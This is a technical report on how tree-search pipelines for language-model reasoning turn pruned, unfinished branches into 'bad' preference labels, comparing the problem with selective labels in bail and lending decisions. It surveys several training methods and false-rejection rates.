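# Selective labels in preference data generated by tree search

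## What is a selective label, and how does tree search produce one?

A selective label is an outcome that is observable only if an earlier decision let the case go ahead. The standard example is bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge either releases the defendant until trial or keeps them in jail. The court learns whether a released defendant comes to court, but not whether a detained defendant would have come if released. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out the same gap in lending in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have.

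Language models now produce data with this gap. A model working on a mathematics problem can try several lines of reasoning at once, while a scoring procedure drops the low-scoring ones before they reach an answer. Many training methods then use the dropped lines as examples of bad reasoning, although nobody observed what answers they would have reached.

The formal definition needs two variables. Let $Y^*$ be the outcome a case would have if it went ahead, and let $D$ be the decision, with $D = 1$ for "go ahead" and $D = 0$ for "stop". Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, define the observed label $Y$ as

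$$Y = \begin{cases} Y^* & \text{if } D = 1, \\ \text{missing} & \text{if } D = 0. \end{cases}$$

Judges and banks try to let the good cases through, so the labelled cases differ from the rest in the outcome the model is meant to predict. If a coin flip set $D$ instead, the missing labels would leave less data but do little other harm. Chen and colleagues show that when a model is trained and tested on released defendants, its measured error rate need not approach the error rate on all defendants, however many cases are added. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the user wants to know whether a person will appear in court, but the model has learned whether a person will appear *among those a judge already expected to appear*. How far statistical methods can correct this depends on whether the record contains everything that influenced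 both the decision and the outcome ("missing at random") or omits some of it ("missing not at random"). It also depends on whether every kind of case had some chance of going ahead ("overlap").

### Tree search over reasoning steps

A language model normally writes its reasoning as a single chain of steps, and an early mistake tends to spoil everything that follows. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) measured this with GPT-4 on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. About 60% of the single chains had already failed after their first step. Letting the model explore a tree of partial solutions instead raised its success rate from 4% to 74%.

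In each cycle of the search, a language model called the *policy* takes the problem and the steps so far and proposes several next steps. Each proposal creates a *branch*, a partial line of reasoning. An *evaluator* scores every branch, and the search extends those with the best scores and stops extending the others, which become *pruned branches*. The cycle repeats until a branch reaches a final answer. In the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues had the model rate each branch "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" three times, and kept the best five branches at each level.

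Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, lists three common pruning rules: keep a fixed number of branches across a whole level of the tree (a "beam"), keep a fixed number of branches from each parent, or drop any branch that scores worse than some threshold. Under the first two rules, a branch can be dropped without scoring badly if enough others score slightly higher. A branch dropped from a beam cannot return, and Sharon warns that it may have been on the path to the best solution. Monte Carlo tree search, a family of methods that became known through game-playing programs, tracks how each region of the tree has done so far and searches more where results look good. A branch with poor early results is therefore mostly explored less rather than removed.

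There are also several kinds of evaluator. The simplest is the policy itself, with the language model prompted to judge whether its own partial solution looks promising. Other systems train a separate scorer. A *process reward model* scores each reasoning step between 0 and 1 for correctness, given the steps before it. A *value model* estimates the chance that the attempt will succeed from the current point. The two overlap in practice, because developers often label the training data for process reward models by checking how often a step leads to the right answer. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that add several such signals into one score.

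All of these scores are estimates. None of the implementations Sharon surveyed computed its scores from an explicit model of the problem domain, and those that used a score to guide the search got it from a fitted approximation. Such estimates can reject good candidates. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 solve small crosswords, it treated the correct answer "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as impossible because it took the word for a misspelling of "agenda". They accepted such errors because the scores "only need to be approximately helpful for decision making". That standard is reasonable for guiding a search, which needs only one branch to succeed, but it is much lower than one would want for labels.

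A small example shows how the trouble starts. Suppose the problem is 48 × 25, and the policy proposes three opening steps:

- "48 × 20 = 960."
- "40 × 25 = 1000, so the answer is 1000 plus 8."
- "48 ÷ 4 = 12."

The evaluator scores them 9, 3 and 2 out of 10, and the search keeps only the best one. The policy continues from 960, adds 48 × 5 = 240, and gets the correct answer, 1200. The step that begins with 1000 contains a real mistake, since it never multiplies the 8. But the division is a sound shortcut. Because 25 is a quarter of 100, dividing 48 by 4 and multiplying by 100 also gives 1200, with less work. Division looks like a mistake at the start of a multiplication problem, though, and the evaluator gave it the lowest score. If the policy would have gone on to 1200 from there, the search has made a *false rejection*, meaning it pruned a branch that would have reached a correct answer.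 The search log now holds one success and two pruned branches with low scores, and it doesn't show which of the pruned steps was actually wrong.

The parts of the search line up with those of the older cases as follows. (A scorecard is the points formula by which a lender rates applicants.)

| | Bail | Lending | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case | Defendant | Applicant | Branch |
| Who or what decides | Judge | Scorecard | Evaluator |
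| Case goes ahead ($D = 1$) | Release | Approval | Extension |
| Case stops ($D = 0$) | Detention | Refusal | Pruning |
| Outcome ($Y^*$) | Appears in court or not | Repays or defaults | Final answer right or wrong |

The comparison is a little loose in the row for $D = 1$. A single decision releases a defendant, whereas the evaluator judges an extended branch again at each later step, and the branch's final answer is observed only if it survives every round.

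### Step value

"Would have reached the right answer" needs a more careful definition, because a policy writes with some randomness and can finish the same branch in many ways. A *rollout* is one such continuation, from the branch to a final answer. The *step value* of a branch $b$ under a policy $\pi$ is the probability that a rollout succeeds:

$$V^{\pi}(b) = P(\text{final answer is correct} \mid \text{policy } \pi \text{ continues from } b).$$

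*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the usual way to estimate a step's value. A language model completes the partial solution $N$ times, and if $M$ of the completions end in the correct answer, the estimate is $M/N$. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this fraction the "soft" label and compares it with a "hard" label, which is 1 if at least one completion succeeded and 0 otherwise. The two labels can differ widely. For a branch with a step value of 0.2 and eight completions, the soft label will average 0.2, while the hard label will be 1 with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83%.

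Step value depends on both the branch and the policy. In the earlier example, a policy that has learned the shortcut will nearly always follow "48 ÷ 4 = 12" with 12 × 100, so the step value is close to 1. If another policy tends to multiply 12 by 25 and answer 300, the same step has a value near zero for that policy. Step value can therefore be low even when the step is logically correct, or high despite an error if the policy tends to correct its own mistakes.

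Some researchers make use of this dependence. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends judging a step by how much it improves the chance of success of a "prover" policy, separate from the one being trained. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a version in which the reward for a step is the current policy's success rate from that point plus the progress the step brings to the prover. In this report, the relevant step value is the one under the current policy, because that is the policy training will change. A value model learns to predict success rates under a particular policy, as *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) explains, so its predictions can become inaccurate once training changes that policy.

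### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A finished search tree contains many comparisons, because at each point the policy proposed several steps and the search ended up using one. A *preference pair* consists of two alternative steps from the same point, one marked preferred and the other dispreferred.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, build their training data this way. The policy proposes ten steps at a time and rates each resulting branch itself as "likely" (10 points) or "impossible" (1 point), with the score averaged over repeated ratings. The search keeps the five highest-scoring branches. When it ends, every step on the selected path becomes a preferred step, and every sibling of such a step becomes dispreferred. With one selected path, each full round of ten proposals produces nine pairs. Some of the nine siblings were kept at first but did not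 end up on the selected path; the search discarded the rest as soon as the policy had rated them. In the multiplication example, the same rule would pair "48 × 20 = 960" with "48 ÷ 4 = 12" and mark the shortcut as worse.

The pairs then go into *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a training method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* for human judgements of whole responses. For a single pair of steps the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

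$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid s)} \right).$$

Here $s$ is the problem together with the steps so far, $w$ is the preferred step, and $l$ is the dispreferred one. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, typically a copy of the policy from before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the trained policy must stay to the reference. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.1.

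The loss compares two ratios, one for the preferred step $w$ and one for the dispreferred step $l$. Each ratio is the step's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training. The loss is small when the ratio for $w$ is larger than the ratio for $l$, so each update raises the probability of $w$ and lowers that of $l$. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update is stronger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1, the loss is $\log 2$ for every pair, and all pairs carry the same weight.

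The formula takes the order of the pair as given. It has no term for how sure the evaluator was or whether $l$ was completed. This matters less with human judgements, because the people in the original setting compared completed responses. In a pair from a search tree, $l$ may be only an opening line that the search never continued.

These pairs can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues used no answer key, yet their training improved accuracy across seven datasets by an average of 4.3% over the untrained models' ordinary chains of reasoning. The evaluator's judgments were evidently often right, but that average doesn't show how many sound steps were labeled as dispreferred.

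### The self-improvement loop

Training on search trees lets the policy learn to produce directly what it could previously find only by searching. A developer can then search again with the improved policy, label the new trees and train on them. Wei and colleagues count this among the two main uses of tree search with language models, along with improving answers at inference time, and trace the idea to reinforcement learning and self-play.

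Bail and lending data also involve a loop. According to D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the core of the selective labels problem is that the data come from the decision system one hopes to improve. In a self-improvement loop, this is true in every round. When the policy is also its own evaluator, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues, each round of training can change both the proposals and the scores. If a round makes "48 ÷ 4 = 12" less probable, the next search will propose it less often, so there will be fewer chances to discover that it works.

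### Where the comparison with the courts breaks down

When a judge detains someone, no one observes whether that person would have appeared in court if released, and a careful analyst treats that outcome as unknown. Court records can make it look known. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) studied 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania and found that only 0.01% of the defendants who were denied bail had failed to appear. Nearly all the others are labeled "appeared", but they were in jail, so the label is almost no evidence of what they would have done if released. Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of handling such cases. One, "detention-as-failure", assumes the judge was right each time and relabels every detained defendant as someone who would have missed court. They state this assumption openly and call it unverifiable, like those behind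 the other four. The choice among the five affected the models' predictions, sometimes more than the choice of model did.

Search pipelines routinely treat pruned branches as failures, which is like counting defendants detained before trial as having violated bail. When the evaluator gives a branch a low score, the search prunes it, and the branch enters the training data as a bad example. This is a *verdict label*, which records the evaluator's assessment of an unfinished branch. An *outcome label* records whether rollouts from the branch reached a correct answer. The two can look identical in a dataset, since both can appear as a plain "good" or "bad".

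The other, more encouraging difference is that a pruned branch can be rerun, whereas a court can't go back and release a detained defendant to see what would have happened before trial. Anyone who has kept the branch's text can give it back to the policy, sample eight continuations of "48 ÷ 4 = 12", and count how many end in 1200. Doing this for pruned branches chosen at random is called running *audit rollouts*. They take computation and require a way to check the final answer, which arithmetic offers and creative writing does not. They also require the version of the policy used in the search, because the same branch may have a different step value under a later version.

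## Which training methods record the evaluator's verdict as if it were the outcome?

Whether a "bad" mark is a verdict label or an outcome label depends on the rule that assigned it, especially on how that rule treats a branch that never reached an answer. *Chain of Preference Optimization*, whose pairs the previous section described, is the clearest case of recording verdicts as outcomes, because it never checks its labels against a correct answer. Most later methods check final answers at some point, but several use the evaluator's score for parts of the tree the search did not explore. A few run every branch to its end, so no outcomes are missing.

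### Labels made only of verdicts

Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 2024 on LLaMA 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are now small and dated. In each round, the model rates its own ten proposals and keeps five. It writes a short justification before each rating, and the researchers shuffle the examples in its prompt between ratings. The search ends when a branch reaches a final answer. The steps on the selected path are then labeled preferred and all their siblings dispreferred, even if the final answer is wrong.

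At most five branches survive a round, including the selected step, so the search dropped at least five of that step's nine siblings on their scores alone. Up to four other siblings survived the round, then either dropped out later or finished without being selected. The search produced more information about these survivors, but the pair does not record it, and nobody compared even the finished ones with a correct answer. About 200 questions produced roughly 6,531 pairs. If each round gave nine pairs, at least about 3,600 contain a step that the search dropped as soon as the model had rated it.

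A surviving step can also be dispreferred to a sibling with a lower score. In one illustration by Zhang and colleagues, a step with a score of 32 is dispreferred to its sibling with 23 because only the sibling lies on the selected path. The scores would fit totals over five ratings, with 10 points for each "likely" and 1 point for each "impossible". Three "likely" and two "impossible" ratings make 32, while two "likely" and three "impossible" make 23. If so, most of the ratings favoured the step whose probability training then lowered.

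The method raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points. The trained models roughly matched full tree search, which took more than 50 times as long. Fine-tuning on the selected paths alone scored 2.7 points lower on average. Zhang and colleagues also raised the share of training data that included dispreferred steps from 0% to 100%, and accuracy climbed throughout. But preferred steps without a dispreferred partner went into ordinary imitation training and the rest into DPO, so the experiment increased the amount of DPO along with the share of dispreferred steps.

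In another experiment, which bears more directly on the verdicts, Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the dispreferred steps, with equal amounts of training data: only the lowest-scoring sibling, only siblings that scored below the selected step, or all siblings. Accuracy barely differed. If a low score were good evidence of a bad step, the lowest-scoring siblings should have made cleaner negative examples than a mixture that included siblings scoring above the selected step. They concluded that the selected path separates good steps from bad ones better than the intermediate scores do. The choice of sibling may also hardly matter, as long as there is something to contrast with the preferred step. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it was small. It used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on Bamboogle, a benchmark of 125 questions, where the method's gain (from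 29.6% to 32.0%) amounts to three questions.

A second round of training brought that model to 33.6% on Bamboogle, and a further round lowered its accuracy again. When the trained models used tree search to answer, accuracy did not rise consistently and sometimes fell. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training had made the proposals less varied, leaving fewer distinct options to search.

Whole solutions at least have an ending, but comparing them with DPO provides no training signal from the opening steps they share. The DPO gradient contains the difference $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(w) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(l)$, so the terms for those steps cancel. On Bamboogle, the shared openings made up 28% of the length, and switching to whole-solution pairs lowered accuracy by 4.6% in relative terms. Step-level pairs avoid the cancellation and also allow training on unfinished branches.

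### Values that mix checked answers with self-evaluation

Monte Carlo tree search returns to the same steps many times, so a step's score can reflect finished answers as well as the step's initial evaluation. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs this way in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*. Their search moves down the tree by choosing the child with the highest sum of current value and a bonus, which is larger for steps that are more probable under the policy and shrinks with each visit. At the edge of the tree, the search adds new steps until it reaches an answer, then updates the value of every step along the path.

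Each partial solution $s$ gets a score $R(s) = O(s) + C(s)$. The outcome term $O$ is 1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for anything unfinished. The term $C$ is a self-evaluation, namely the probability that the policy gives to the option "correct" when a prompt asks it to assess the solution so far. The reward for a step $a$ that leads from $s$ to $s'$ is the change in this score, and the value $Q$ of the step adds what came afterwards:

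$$Q(s,a) = R(s') - R(s) + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s') = \frac{\sum_{i} N_i Q_i}{\sum_{i} N_i}.$$

The sum runs over the next steps after $s'$. The search has visited the $i$-th of these steps $N_i$ times, and the step's value is $Q_i$, so $V(s')$ is an average of these values that gives more weight to steps visited more often. The constant $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

The problem 48 × 25 again serves as an example, with $\gamma = 1$ and invented self-evaluations. The bare problem has a self-evaluation of 0.5. The step "48 × 20 = 960" raises it to 0.8, for a reward of 0.3. The search then continues to the correct answer, 1200, which has an outcome term of 1 and a self-evaluation of 0.9. The second reward is 1 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.1, so the value of the opening step is 0.3 + 1.1 = 1.4. The shortcut "48 ÷ 4 = 12" lowers the self-evaluation from 0.5 to 0.2, for a reward of −0.3. If the search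 never continues from the shortcut, its value is just that reward.

If the search had followed the shortcut to 1200, the second reward would have been 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7, and the value would also have come to 1.4. Once the search has followed a single path to its end, the intermediate self-evaluations cancel, and only the first and last scores remain. In an unvisited child nothing has cancelled, so its value is entirely the evaluator's verdict. The value of a child with one or two visits depends on one or two answers, which the policy may have got right or wrong by luck.

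At each depth of the tree, Xie and colleagues label the child with the highest value as preferred and the child with the lowest as dispreferred. A step that led to a wrong answer has the −1 included in its value, so it usually ranks below a step that the search never followed. The unfollowed step tends to rank last when its siblings have done well, but in those cases the problem may be easy enough that the unfollowed step would also have succeeded.

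Xie and colleagues expected noise in these labels and softened them. Their loss treats each pair as having a probability $\alpha$ of being in the wrong order, with

$$\alpha = \frac{N_l}{N_w + N_l},$$

where $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the visits to the preferred and the dispreferred step. If the search visited the two equally often, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the pair exerts no net push at the start of training. With nine visits against one, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the push is strong. As a measure of how much the search favoured one step, this makes sense. As a measure of what anyone knows about the outcome, it is backwards: the fewer times the search followed the dispreferred step, the more certain its label becomes.

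Much therefore depends on the self-evaluation, which Xie and colleagues found weak unless the prompt contained the reference answer. They measured how often it scored a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it did so 76.6% of the time with the reference answer and 48.1% without. On GSM8K, an easier set of grade-school word problems, the rates were 74.7% with the answer and 62.0% without. Even an evaluator given the reference answer may score a sound step too low if the step takes an unusual route to that answer.

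The training still raised accuracy on MATH from 28.9% to 32.2%, and to 34.7% when the search also had access to worked solutions. Those solutions raised the accuracy of the training signals from 81.2% to 97.9%, so nearly one signal in five was wrong without them. Training on pairs of whole responses, which took a similar amount of computation to produce, did about as well (32.9%) as training on step-level pairs without worked solutions.

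### Answer checks on the finished pairs

A developer can also let verdicts guide the search and then add a pair to the training data only if the answers agree. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) trains a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, reading passages and searching again. The evaluator, a process reward model, writes a rationale and then marks a step 1 or 0. The paper scores a final answer by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

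A finished answer adds its F1, discounted for depth, to the total of every step above it and adds one to each step's visit count. A verdict on an unfinished step also adds to the totals but does not change the counts. Suppose a step has led to two finished answers worth 0.4 each, so its average is 0.4. One favourable verdict on a child at depth 2 adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$ to its total and raises the average to 0.805, although the search has found no better answer. The method then adds 0.3 to the value of any step that itself received a 1. Two siblings form a candidate pair if their values differ by more than 0.01, a gap that a single verdict easily creates.

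Kim and colleagues then keep only pairs in which the preferred step has an F1 of at least 0.2 and beats the dispreferred step by at least another 0.2. This filter cuts the data from 39,578 pairs to 15,877 and removes the pairs whose steps differed only in the evaluator's verdict. Average exact-match accuracy over five benchmarks was 34.5% with the filter and 34.7% without, and average F1 was the same. Training on the discarded pairs evidently helped little and did no visible harm. Those pairs also include some with small differences in F1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verdicts.

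If a step with no finished descendants counts as having an F1 of zero, the filter can accept it as a failure even though nobody observed it fail. This probably affects few pairs, because each point in the tree has only three children, most pairs come from depths 2 and 3, and the search runs 64 times per question and visits untried children first.

Kim and colleagues would dispute that an outcome label is automatically better than a verdict label. A model can retrieve the wrong passage and still reach the right answer, and outcome labels then reward the bad retrieval. They want verdicts in the data in order to penalize these cases. This is a fair point, because a verdict label is wrong about the outcome only if someone reads it as a claim about the outcome.

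Their evidence that the verdicts help is mixed. Removing them lowered average exact match from 34.5% to 32.7%. But giving the verdict a weight of 0.5 in a step's value produced 31.4%, worse than using no verdicts, and a weight of 1 produced 33.4%. With swings of that size, a 1.8-point gain at the best setting is not strong evidence. The verdicts were also least reliable in the middle of the reasoning. The process reward model was trained on labels from QwQ-32B, an open model. When Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled 500 of the steps, the two sets of labels matched for 91% of final answers, 77% of searches and only 56% of pure reasoning steps. Such steps were rare in this training data but would make up nearly all of it in mathematics.

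*Self-Evolved Preference Optimization for Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Small Language Models* (Singh, Chakraborty and Nambi, 2025) describes a method that prunes more heavily but labels more carefully. The policy proposes five steps at a time, and a process reward model scores them. The search keeps only the highest- and lowest-scoring steps and drops the other three without labeling them. It continues until it has two complete solutions, one built from the highest-scoring steps and one from the lowest-scoring, then compares both with the known answer.

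In 68% of cases, both solutions were correct. Labeling steps by the verdict would have marked every step of the lower-rated solution as bad, even though that solution reached the right answer. Easy problems probably explain part of this figure, since the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already solved 83.9% of GSM8K before this training. Singh and colleagues saw the cases with two correct solutions mainly as a shortage of negative examples. For these problems, they had a smaller model from the same family propose ten steps at a time until it produced a solution that was actually wrong. When both original solutions were wrong, they asked the policy to find its mistakes and try again. After training on the resulting pairs, the policy's accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose from 53.8% to 63.2%.

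Here the evaluator's verdict determines which branches the search follows, and the final answer confirms which member of the pair ranks higher. A wrong final answer still doesn't show which step went wrong. It also understates the value of the early steps, because the search continued from them by taking the worst-rated step each time, which the policy wouldn't normally do.

### "Bad" only after repeated failure

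*FastMCTS* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use an evaluator to score unfinished branches. Its search begins with three complete solutions to a problem. In each later cycle, it picks a point in the tree and writes two more complete solutions from there. Every step of every solution stays in the tree, and a step's score is the fraction of solutions through it that succeeded. A language model compares the final answers with the correct one. It also checks the reasoning for errors, so that lucky guesses don't count as successes. The labels therefore still depend partly on the model's judgement.

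To form pairs, Li and colleagues assume that if a solution ends correctly, all its steps were correct, but that a wrong ending does not make every step wrong. They call a step "low-quality" only if the search has tried it several times and its score is still zero, and they pair it with a sibling that led to a correct answer. If the search has tried each sibling only once, they pair the two whole branches, which both have endings, instead of judging the single step.

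The safety of this depends on how many tries "several" means. A step with value $V$ fails $n$ independent rollouts in a row with probability $(1-V)^n$. For a step that succeeds one time in five, that is 64% after two tries, 41% after four and 17% after eight. With the 16 cycles that Li and colleagues used for their training data, the search produces about 33 solutions per problem, and few of them pass through any given step deep in the tree. The search also tends to try a step less often once it has failed. Some "low-quality" steps will therefore be merely difficult for this policy, though all of them will have failed in actual rollouts.

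A round of DPO on the cautiously labeled pairs, run after fine-tuning on the correct solutions, raised the average over eight benchmarks modestly, from 55.6% to 56.6%. In a similar experiment with Chinese school problems, accuracy stayed at 62.3% on one test and rose from 89.3% to 89.8% on the other.

### Following every branch

In all the methods so far, the search allocates rollouts by how good each step looks. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) remove that influence by giving siblings equal budgets. They train a simulated client together with a coach that helps people change their habits. From a chosen point in a conversation, the coach writes three alternative replies, the client answers each in three ways, and the two repeat this once. No branches are pruned by score, so the tree ends in 81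 conversations, with 27 below each of the coach's first three replies.

Equal budgets solve the selection problem, but the labels still record a judge's opinion of a conversation rather than whether the client changed. Conversations about exercise or drinking have no correct answers to check against, so a language model scores each of the coach's turns from 1 to 5 on three qualities, one of which is empathy. A reply's value is its own score plus the discounted average value of what follows. A reply is preferred if it is at least as good as its rival on all three qualities and better on at least one. Long and colleagues report that a trained practitioner, ranking pairs blind, agreed strongly with this judge. The trained coach averaged 4.24, against 3.99 for GPT-5.5 with the scoring rules in its prompt, but the same kind of judge gave those scores too.

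Reinforcement learning can treat steps equally and still check the final answers. In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) train models that answer questions with a search engine. They first sample a few complete attempts, then pick random points in them and run a new continuation from each point to a final answer. Because the points are random, a step's apparent quality doesn't affect whether it gets a second continuation. Starting partway through an attempt also takes less computation than starting over. Two full attempts with two extra continuations each yield six final answers for about as much computation as four full attempts.

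The reward comes only from the final answer. The method compares each attempt's reward with the average in its own tree and with the average across all trees for the same question, and raises or lowers the probability of its steps accordingly. Where two continuations part ways, the one that succeeded gains at the expense of the one that failed. Ji and colleagues show that, if rewards are simply 1 or 0, the comparison within a tree has the gradient

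$$p_{\text{win}}\, p_{\text{loss}} \left( \nabla \log p_{\text{win}} - \nabla \log p_{\text{loss}} \right),$$

where $p_{\text{win}}$ and $p_{\text{loss}}$ are the policy's probabilities of the successful and the failed continuation. The bracket is the same as in step-level DPO, and only the weight in front differs. Training of this kind therefore learns from step-level preferences without anyone having labelled an unfinished step.

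With so few answers per question, a sound step will often look bad because its one continuation went wrong. These errors tend to average out over many questions, whereas an evaluator biased against division shortcuts will mark them down every time. Judging steps by their continuations keeps this advantage only if every continuation finishes. ESPO, for example, does not meet this condition, because it stops some rollouts early and marks them as failures.

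### How common each kind of label is

The evidence consists of passing remarks, usually from researchers introducing a rival method, and none is based on a count of methods in use. Ji and colleagues write that tree search has proved effective for building DPO datasets before training but is seldom used during reinforcement learning. They add that most reinforcement learning for agents uses a single reward for the final outcome. Li and colleagues describe rejection sampling, in which a developer samples complete solutions and keeps the correct ones, as the common way to produce reasoning data. Kim and colleagues complain that other step-level methods for search-assisted question answering still score steps by the final answer.

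These remarks suggest that labels based purely on the evaluator's verdicts are a minority wherever an answer key exists, and that mixed labels occur mostly in preference data built from search trees in advance. Where no answer key exists, as in coaching, verdicts may be the only available source of labels.

The table orders the methods from those that record verdicts to those that record outcomes. The coaching method comes last because it doesn't fit on that scale. It follows every branch, but a judge supplies every score.

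| Method | Basis of the label | What makes a step "bad" | A branch with no final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Verdict only | It is a sibling of a step on the selected path | Counts as bad |
| Xie and colleagues | Mixed | It has the lowest value among its siblings | Has a value based on self-evaluation |
| Kim and colleagues | Mixed, then an answer filter | Its value is lower, and its F1 is lower by at least 0.2 | Can add to values, but a verdict alone cannot make a pair |
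| Singh and colleagues | Verdict selects, answer confirms | It lies on the lowest-rated path, and that path ends wrongly | Gets no label |
| Li and colleagues | Mostly outcome | Several tries all failed while a sibling succeeded | Does not occur |
| Ji and colleagues | Outcome only | Its finished answers earn less than average | Does not occur |
| Long and colleagues | Judge's scores, equal budgets | Its continuations score lower | No answer key exists |

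## How often would a pruned branch have reached the right answer?

A "false rejection rate" can mean two things, because the same mistakes can be a share of two different totals. Suppose a search creates 1,000 branches and prunes 750, and a researcher then lets every branch run to a final answer, including the pruned ones. With invented counts, the result might be:

| | Would reach the right answer | Would reach a wrong answer | Total |
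|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned | 60 | 690 | 750 |
| Kept | 90 | 160 | 250 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 750 pruned branches, 60 were false rejections, so if every pruned branch became a bad example, 8% of the "bad" labels would be wrong. This *label error rate* matters most to someone who trains on pruned branches. The same 60 branches are 40% of the 150 that would have succeeded. This *miss rate* matters to someone who only wants the search to find an answer.

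A low label error rate is weak evidence of a good evaluator when few branches would succeed anyway. In the example, pruning 750 branches at random would give a label error rate of about 15%, which is simply the overall success rate. The two rates are related by

$$\text{label error rate} = \text{miss rate} \times \frac{\text{share of branches that would succeed}}{\text{share of branches pruned}},$$

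which here gives 0.40 × 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.08. Without the two shares on the right, nobody can work out one rate from the other.

In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) train small transformers to decide, at each state of a logic or graph-coloring puzzle, whether to continue or backtrack. They use the miss rate, which is the share of viable states that the transformer abandons. A state is viable if at least one solution is still reachable from it.

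A good branch has to survive every check on the way to its answer, so even a small rate of wrongful rejection compounds. If each check wrongly rejects the branch with probability $r$, independently of the others, the branch survives $m$ checks with probability $(1-r)^m$. With a 5% rate and ten checks, that is about 60%. The checks may also be inconsistent. Phua and colleagues found that a transformer trained in the usual way could produce different decisions for the same state depending on how the search reached it.

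None of the experiments below fills in all four cells of the table for a tree search. Each gives part of the table, usually with its own denominator.

### Letting stopped rollouts finish

The most direct measurement comes from reinforcement learning on single chains of reasoning, where stopping a rollout early plays the part of pruning. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, wanted to avoid spending computation on rollouts that had already gone wrong. Their method stops a rollout when two signals look bad together. One signal is how far the policy has strayed from its own most probable text. At each token, the method computes the gap

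$$g_t = \log \frac{p_t^{\text{top}}}{p_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gave to the token it sampled, and $p_t^{\text{top}}$ is the probability of its most probable token at that point. The gap is zero if the policy sampled its most probable token. If it sampled a token with probability 0.06 when the most probable one had 0.6, the gap is log 10, or about 2.3. The method standardizes the gaps against recent batches and keeps a running average $z_t$, in which the newest token has a weight of 0.1.

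The other signal is $V(s_t)$, a value model's estimate of the reward that the rollout will earn, given the text so far, $s_t$. The rollout stops when

$$z_t > \beta \cdot \max(V(s_t),\, 0.2).$$

A rollout with a high estimated value can therefore contain more improbable tokens before the rule stops it. The multiplier $\beta$ adjusts during training to keep the share of stopped rollouts near 25%. The rule stays off until the value model has stabilized, for at most the first tenth of training steps. Every stopped rollout gets a reward of −1 and counts as a failure, although its final answer is unknown. In this report's terms, the rollout gets a verdict label instead of an outcome label.

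To find out how often the rule was wrong, Li and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and had the rule mark the token where it would have stopped a rollout, but let the rollout continue to its answer. They left the tokens after the mark out of the training update, so the policy learned as if the rollout had ended there. They then counted the rollouts that the rule would have stopped but that ended correctly, which averaged 2.7%.

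Unfortunately, they describe this figure in two ways. In one passage, 2.7% of the trajectories in each batch could have given correct answers but the rule cut them off. That makes it a share of all rollouts. In another, the policy misses 2.7% of the potentially correct trajectories, which would make it the miss rate. The difference matters for the labels:

- If it is a share of all rollouts, then 27 of every 1,000 rollouts are false stops. At the target rate, the rule stops 250 of the 1,000, so 10.8% of the stopped rollouts, or about one in nine, would have been right.
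- If it is the miss rate, the answer depends on how many rollouts would have succeeded. Suppose half would have. Then the rule wrongly stops 2.7% of 500, or about 13 or 14 rollouts, and the label error rate is 5.4%, about one in 19.

Under the second reading, the label error rate can't exceed 10.8%, or about one in nine, because at most all 1,000 rollouts could have succeeded. This limit assumes that the rule stopped 25% of rollouts, but 25% was only the target. If the 2.7% average includes the warm-up, when the rule stopped nothing, the later error rate was also a little higher. The rule is still far better than chance. If half of all rollouts would succeed, stopping them at random would make half of the failure labels wrong.

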